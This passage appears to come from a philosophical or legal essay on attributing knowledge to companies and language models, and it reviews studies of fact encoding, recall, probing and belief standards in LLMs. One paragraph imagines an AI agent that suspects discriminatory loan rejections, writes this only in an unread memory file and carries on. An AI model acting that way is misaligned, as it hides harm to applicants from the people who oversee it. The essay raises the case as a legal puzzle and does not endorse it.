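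Applying Diamantis's conditions also requires care about *which* information the algorithm holds. Suppose a bank's program learns to reject applicants from certain neighborhoods, most of whose residents belong to one ethnic minority. The program constantly uses applicants' addresses, and on Diamantis's view the bank knows those. But the program may have no state that represents the fact that it is disadvantaging a minority. Nobody can retrieve that fact until someone compares the rejection rates.

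The law can still hold the bank responsible for not making the comparison. It distinguishes actual knowledge from constructive knowledge, which it attributes to those who had a reasonable opportunity to find something out and didn't. Perrier proposes that a company has actual knowledge when it has run a sufficiently reliable procedure, and constructive knowledge when such a procedure was available. For example, if a manufacturer's monitoring system reports that a medical device is failing 0.1 percent of the time, twice the permitted rate, the manufacturer has actual knowledge of a possible defect. If a bank could easily have adopted a much better fraud detector but kept an old one to save money, it may have constructive knowledge of the fraud it missed. Perrier calls constructive knowledge a legal artifice, and it is a judgment about what the bank should have known.

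Willful blindness is different again, because it requires a deliberate choice not to find out. Perrier suggests that failing to run a fast, reliable search that takes few resources could be evidence of it. This is reasonable if somebody had grounds for suspicion, but a company with a good search system could run millions of such searches and has to skip nearly all of them. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The availability of an easy search shows that the company could have learned the fact, but an email telling staff not to run the search would show that somebody wanted to stay ignorant.

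AI agents could make such cases harder. Suppose an agent that reviews a bank's loans writes in its memory file that the rejections look discriminatory, but carries on because its instructions cover only processing times. No employee reads the file. If the agent were a human clerk, a court that accepted the collective doctrine could attribute the clerk's suspicion to the bank. With an agent, the court would first have to decide whether the sentence in the file recorded anyone's suspicion.

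## Experiments on what language models store and can recall

Researchers can't read a language model's parameters the way they can read an agent's memory file, so they infer what the parameters store from the model's answers or from its internal activity while it answers. They usually ask the model a question and check its answer. A wrong answer may mean that the model never encoded the fact in its parameters, or that it encoded the fact but failed to recall it. Three recent studies try to distinguish these two cases. Each uses its own test, so the same model can count as knowing a fact in one study but not in another.

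### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by how well a model's scores sort right answers from wrong ones. They collect plausible answers to a question and form every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer. Some scoring method then gives each answer a number, and the degree of knowledge, K, is

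K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs.

If K is 1, the model knows the fact fully. Looking at many answers avoids some problems with marking just one. The reply a model gives depends on how the surrounding program picks tokens, and a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City".

The result depends on whether the scores are external or internal. External scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model would produce the answer. Another is the probability that it would pick "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. An internal score can use the activity inside the model. The team trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from that activity whether the answer is right.

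In one example from the study, Google's Gemma 2 is asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The example has two right answers and four wrong ones, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
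| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

In the first column of scores, "Volvo" scores higher than every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for answer length lowers it to 2/8. In the next column, "Volvo Buses" scores above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count, while "Volvo" scores above two, so K is 5/8. The probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones, so K is 1. How well Gemma 2 knows who makes the bus, by this measure, depends on which scores are used.

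Full knowledge in this sense is compatible with a lot of doubt, because K measures only the order of the scores, not their size. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, and with a cutoff of 0.5 it would classify all six answers as wrong.

The full experiment used Meta's Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2, three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Gekhman and colleagues asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, who made a product, who wrote a book or which label represents a musician. They picked these topics because the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to every question and had another language model mark them. For 64 percent of the questions, the correct answer didn't come up, so they added it from their dataset.

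The researchers trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. For each question, they paired the model's right answer with a wrong one obtained by further sampling. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knows *an* answer to the question, rather than which answer is right.

The probe gave a higher K than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, so if the best external score ranked half of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank about 70 percent correctly. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The share fell to 7.2 percent when the model also had to give the correct answer a probability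 below 1 percent.

This is recognition, which can be much easier than supplying an answer. The program that stores N can recognize a factor by dividing, but no calculation on the words "Volvo Buses" reveals who built the B58. If the scores favor the right company, the cause must be something the model learned or a clue in the question, which here includes the name "Volvo".

### Encoded but not known

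Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, relied only on models' outputs, so they could test commercial models whose internal activity they couldn't inspect. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To see whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the passage up to the answer and had it continue. They also tried the same passage with a question at the end. To see whether the model *knew* the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two asked for the item the passage mentions later ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed the direction ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). In each direction, one question used the passage's phrasing and the other used a more natural one.

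The model answered everything eight times. If g(q) is the share of its gradable answers to question q that are right, then

- the model encodes the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for *at least one* of the two tasks with the passage;
- the model knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for *all four* questions without it.

A model that gets five out of eight answers right on each of the four questions therefore knows the fact, while a model that gets all eight right on three questions but only four on the other doesn't. By this definition, Jack, who can connect his neighbor with her apartment in only one direction, wouldn't know where she lives. Elga and Rayo's view that he is a borderline case seems closer to how people use the word "know".

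Calderon and colleagues also asked the questions with and without what they call thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
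| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The fourth profile covers facts that a model seems to work out or guess from other things it has stored, though the tests may have missed some facts it had encoded.

The team tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and graded more than four million responses. The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but when they answered without thinking, they couldn't recall 25 to 33 percent of them. Larger models store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from one billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85 percent of the facts to 23 percent, but recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

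Gemini 3 Pro had stored most obscure facts but often could not recall them directly. It had encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. It could directly recall 84.6 percent of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3 percent of those from the least visited.

A model passes the encoding test by producing the answer itself, so passing shows more than an outsider's ability to extract the fact. The test fills in one row of an access table, the row for what the model can produce right after being given most of the relevant Wikipedia paragraph. That is a lot of help, rather like the psychotherapist's help to Lucy. The paragraph could also let a model guess the answer, which Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent by discarding facts whose answers the passage made obvious.

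### Reversed questions

Lukas Berglund and colleagues had earlier described the "reversal curse," in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when given B and asked for A. Many researchers took this to mean that models store such facts in only one direction. GPT-5 showed a milder version of the problem. It directly recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded when the questions followed the passage's order, and 74 percent when they reversed it.

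Calderon and colleagues then made the questions multiple-choice, and the disadvantage disappeared. The reversed questions were easier than the others for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the remaining four. The team concludes that the models have the association in both directions and that only recall depends on direction.

The multiple-choice results show that the model contains the information and can use it to answer a reversed question when given the candidates, but they don't show that it has a link from the club to the band. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can start from Oasis, retrieve the Boardwalk, and match it to the question. It could do this for each option using only links from bands to clubs. Someone with an ordinary phone book can find out which of four people has a certain number in the same way, by looking up all four names.

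### What thinking recovers

Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had encoded but didn't directly know, at least in models trained to reason this way. With thinking, the strongest models failed on only 11 or 12 percent of all the facts. Thinking also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from nine percentage points to two.

It isn't obvious why thinking should help a model answer a question like where Oasis first played, since the question requires hardly any reasoning. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of them is right more often by chance. It might let the model infer the fact from others, for example that the band came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there. Or the intermediate text might bring up details that the model needs in order to retrieve the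 stored answer.

The models trained to reason became right more consistently, whereas more variety in their answers would have produced more questions with one or two right answers out of eight. It is harder to rule out that the models inferred the answers. Thinking recovered under 20 percent of the facts that these models hadn't encoded, which fits the idea that it mainly retrieves stored facts, but a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Calderon and colleagues admit this and favor retrieval because answering their questions takes only one step. The gains also seem to depend on training. When the team merely instructed Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, the models produced a right answer at least once for more questions but became less consistent.

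A model that writes three sentences about Manchester and then names the club is drawing on its own parameters, like Lucy on one of her slow days. This matters for possession because nothing new enters the model while it thinks. Whether GPT-5 possesses such a fact then depends on how long it has to answer, and not letting it think roughly triples the number of facts it lacks.

### Supplying the first token

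People with a word on the tip of their tongue can often say it once they hear its first sound. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tried the equivalent on 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. They began each model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. They excluded questions with one-token answers, because the hint would have been the whole answer.

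Depending on the model, this corrected between 21.6 and 48.6 percent of the errors on three sets of English questions, and over 40 percent for 13 of the 16 models. The hint also turned some right answers wrong, but every model gained more than three times as many right answers as it lost. Beginning the reply with a random token lowered every model's accuracy, by 22.7 percentage points on average. In tests on two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy.

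A language model produces its answer from left to right and normally can't take back a token. If it begins with "BMW", it will probably continue about BMW, whatever else it has stored about buses. Sok and colleagues found that models are most uncertain at the first token of an answer, and that their uncertainty there predicts errors nearly as well as their average uncertainty over the whole answer.

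But a first token is also a clue. Someone who is asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, and told that it starts with "P", may say "Paris" without having known. Sok and colleagues designed a control for this, which works as follows:

1. Take questions for which the correct first token wasn't among the model's own likely candidates.
2. Pair each with another question that has the same type of answer. The Olympics question might go with one whose answer is London.
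3. Choose the pairs so that, for each question, the model gives the two possible starts about the same probability in advance.
4. Give both hints to both questions, and measure how confidently the model completes each answer.

If a hint helps only by narrowing down the options, the model should complete "P" and "L" with equal confidence when asked about 1900. If the model has stored the answer, it should be more confident after "P". Each token is the right hint for one question and the wrong hint for the other, so effects specific to either token cancel out.

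In the four models tested this way, the right and wrong hints made the model abandon its original answer about equally often. For the smaller Llama model, the figures were 74 percent of the questions with the right hint and 78 percent with the wrong one. But the models completed the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 60 to 67 percent of the questions, where chance would give 50. With more than a thousand questions per model, that difference is far too large to be an accident, though it is modest. On at least a third of the questions, the wrong start produced the more confident answer, so a good part of what the hint corrects may be intelligent guessing, though the control doesn't measure how much.

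A comparison with reasoning supports the same conclusion. When the smaller Llama model reasoned through each question 16 times, at least one attempt was right for 77 percent of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59 percent of all its errors. The hint and reasoning therefore overlap in the errors they correct, though less than the 77 percent figure alone suggests.

The models seldom found the right start on their own. Sok and colleagues had the smaller Llama model try 36 first characters and choose among the results by its own scores, but this helped little because the model usually scored its original wrong start higher. A person who already has the answer can get the model to produce it by supplying one token, but without that token the model still outputs "BMW".

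### Does the model use what a probe finds?

The largest claims about hidden knowledge rest on probes, which are separate programs that researchers train for their own purposes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, warns that a model's activity may contain "leftover" information from earlier steps that no later step reads. The recording in the crude go-kart was information of this kind.

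A probe's score might also partly reflect what the probe learned in training rather than what the model stores. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, summarized in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). They assigned every word a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them well only by memorizing them. Its score on the real task is therefore evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds its score on the random one.

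Even a sound probe can detect information that doesn't determine the model's answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to report a value from its prompt. When the model gave the wrong value, a probe on its last layer still identified the right one 74 percent of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested how much of what a probe detects also affects a model's answers. They took a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 and used a second network to break the model's activity into thousands of features. They ranked these features by how strongly the probe weighted them, and separately by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing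 features that ranked highly in both changed the model's answer for up to 27 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for an equal number that mattered only for the probe and 1 percent for random ones. Most of the features this probe weighted heavily had little effect on the answer, but some clearly did affect it, so the result weakens the evidence from probes without making it worthless.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, raise almost the opposite doubt, that supposedly hidden knowledge may be barely hidden. They asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Given one of each, an internal probe scored the valid one higher 96 percent of the time. The model's own output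 scores did nearly as well. "YES" always scored higher than "NO", but its lead was larger for the valid conclusion 89 percent of the time. Changing only the size of the lead required to count as a "YES" raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect.

This explains some cases of hidden knowledge, but it can't fully explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the scores, and moving a threshold doesn't change that order. When Gemma 2 gives "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" the same score for correctness, no threshold can separate them. Another finding by Villuri and colleagues is a more serious challenge to such results. In the usual kind of experiment, where a model writes its own answers and a probe scores them, a simple program using only ten features of the answer's text did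 as well as the probes or better. Comparing different answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues do, removes clues that come from the question's difficulty, but not clues in how the answers are worded.

### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Finding information in a model may not be enough to show that the model believes it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating an internal state as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

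Accuracy requires that the beliefs read off a model be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained a probe that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their data contained no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probe had apparently detected something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences. Adding negated examples to the training data would remove that confusion, but others are harder to remove. For example, the true sentences on any list of settled facts will also be the ones that are easy to confirm online.

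Coherence means that the extracted beliefs fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should reject the claim that Paris isn't in France, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model won't be confident both that it is and that it isn't. Coherence is too weak a standard on its own, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

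Uniformity requires that one way of reading a model's beliefs work for every subject, from cities to arithmetic. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against it in 2023, when the patterns that separated true from false sentences seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. Uniformity is also the hardest of the four requirements to justify as a condition for belief. If Inga's brain stored street names and faces in different codes, she would still believe that the museum is on 53rd Street. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the requirement is pragmatic, since a uniform code would let researchers find out what a model believes even when they don't know the answer themselves.

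The standard of use answers the objection to probes by requiring that the model rely on the state when it determines its output, as a person relies on a belief. Researchers can test this by changing the state and observing the output. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, altered its activity from the pattern for true statements to the pattern for false ones, and checked whether its answers got worse. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a broader test in which someone going out in the rain asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that state to give advice.

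Such tests are difficult to design because a belief's effect depends on what else is happening in the model. An honest model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but their statements differ. Still, a functionalist should care about this standard most, since it concerns what the state causes.

The Volvo probe meets some of these standards. It ranks answers accurately, and a single probe worked for spouses, manufacturers, authors and record labels, which is a limited kind of uniformity. Gekhman and colleagues didn't alter the activity it reads, so nobody knows whether the model uses what the probe found. Whatever Gemma 2 had stored about the bus didn't control its answer when it said "BMW". But when it judged proposed answers, "Volvo Buses" tied for first. If the same stored information influenced that judgment, Gemma 2 possesses the fact for judging answers but not for giving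 them, like the patient with visual agnosia.

### Matching the measures to the criteria

Most of these measures are about accessibility. They differ in how much help the model gets and in who does the extracting.

| Measure | Closest criterion | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by a probe | None, unless the model also uses the information | The probe does the extracting |
| Ranking by the probability of producing an answer | Accessibility for recall | One wording of each question |
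| Ranking by the model's judgment of proposed answers | Accessibility for recognition, and endorsement in the sense of assertion | Someone else supplies the answers |
| Encoded | Accessibility in one favorable setting | The passage may help the model guess |
| Known | Accessibility across wordings and directions | One failed question is enough to fail |
| Known with thinking | Ease of retrieval, in computation | The model may infer the fact |
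| Corrected by a first token | Ease of retrieval, in prompting | The hint gives information away |
| Coherence | Integration | Covers logical relations and rewording, but few other connections |
| Use | Endorsement, in the sense of acting on the information | Hard to test outside simple tasks |

The three recall studies barely test endorsement or integration. None of them challenges a model's answer to see whether the model keeps it, as Slocum and colleagues did with implanted facts. They also don't check whether a model that names the capital of France places that city in France, an omission that Gekhman and colleagues point out. Experiments that edit a fact and look for changes in related answers are better suited to testing integration. The recall studies don't test past endorsement either, unsurprisingly, since nothing a model learns in pre-training would pass such a test.

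None of the measures tests constancy. Otto consults his notebook without being asked, but in all three recall studies the researchers ask for the fact. A model could answer every such question correctly and still fail to use the fact when a task required it and nobody mentioned it. This worry has some support, since *Beyond Questions* (2026) cites work suggesting that models may express different knowledge in artificial tests than in response to ordinary requests.

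A test of constancy would have to check whether a model uses a fact without being asked for it. Researchers could first confirm that a model gives the museum's address when asked. In a fresh conversation, they could then have it plan a day's walk through Manhattan that includes the museum, or proofread a guidebook that puts the museum on 51st Street. They would measure how often the right address affects the result, counting only facts that the model can recall when asked. Slocum and colleagues' estimation tasks come closest, because they depend on an implanted fact without asking for it. But an estimation task still prompts the model to look for relevant facts, whereas in the proofreading task the model would have to notice a wrong street in a sentence that gives no sign of an error.
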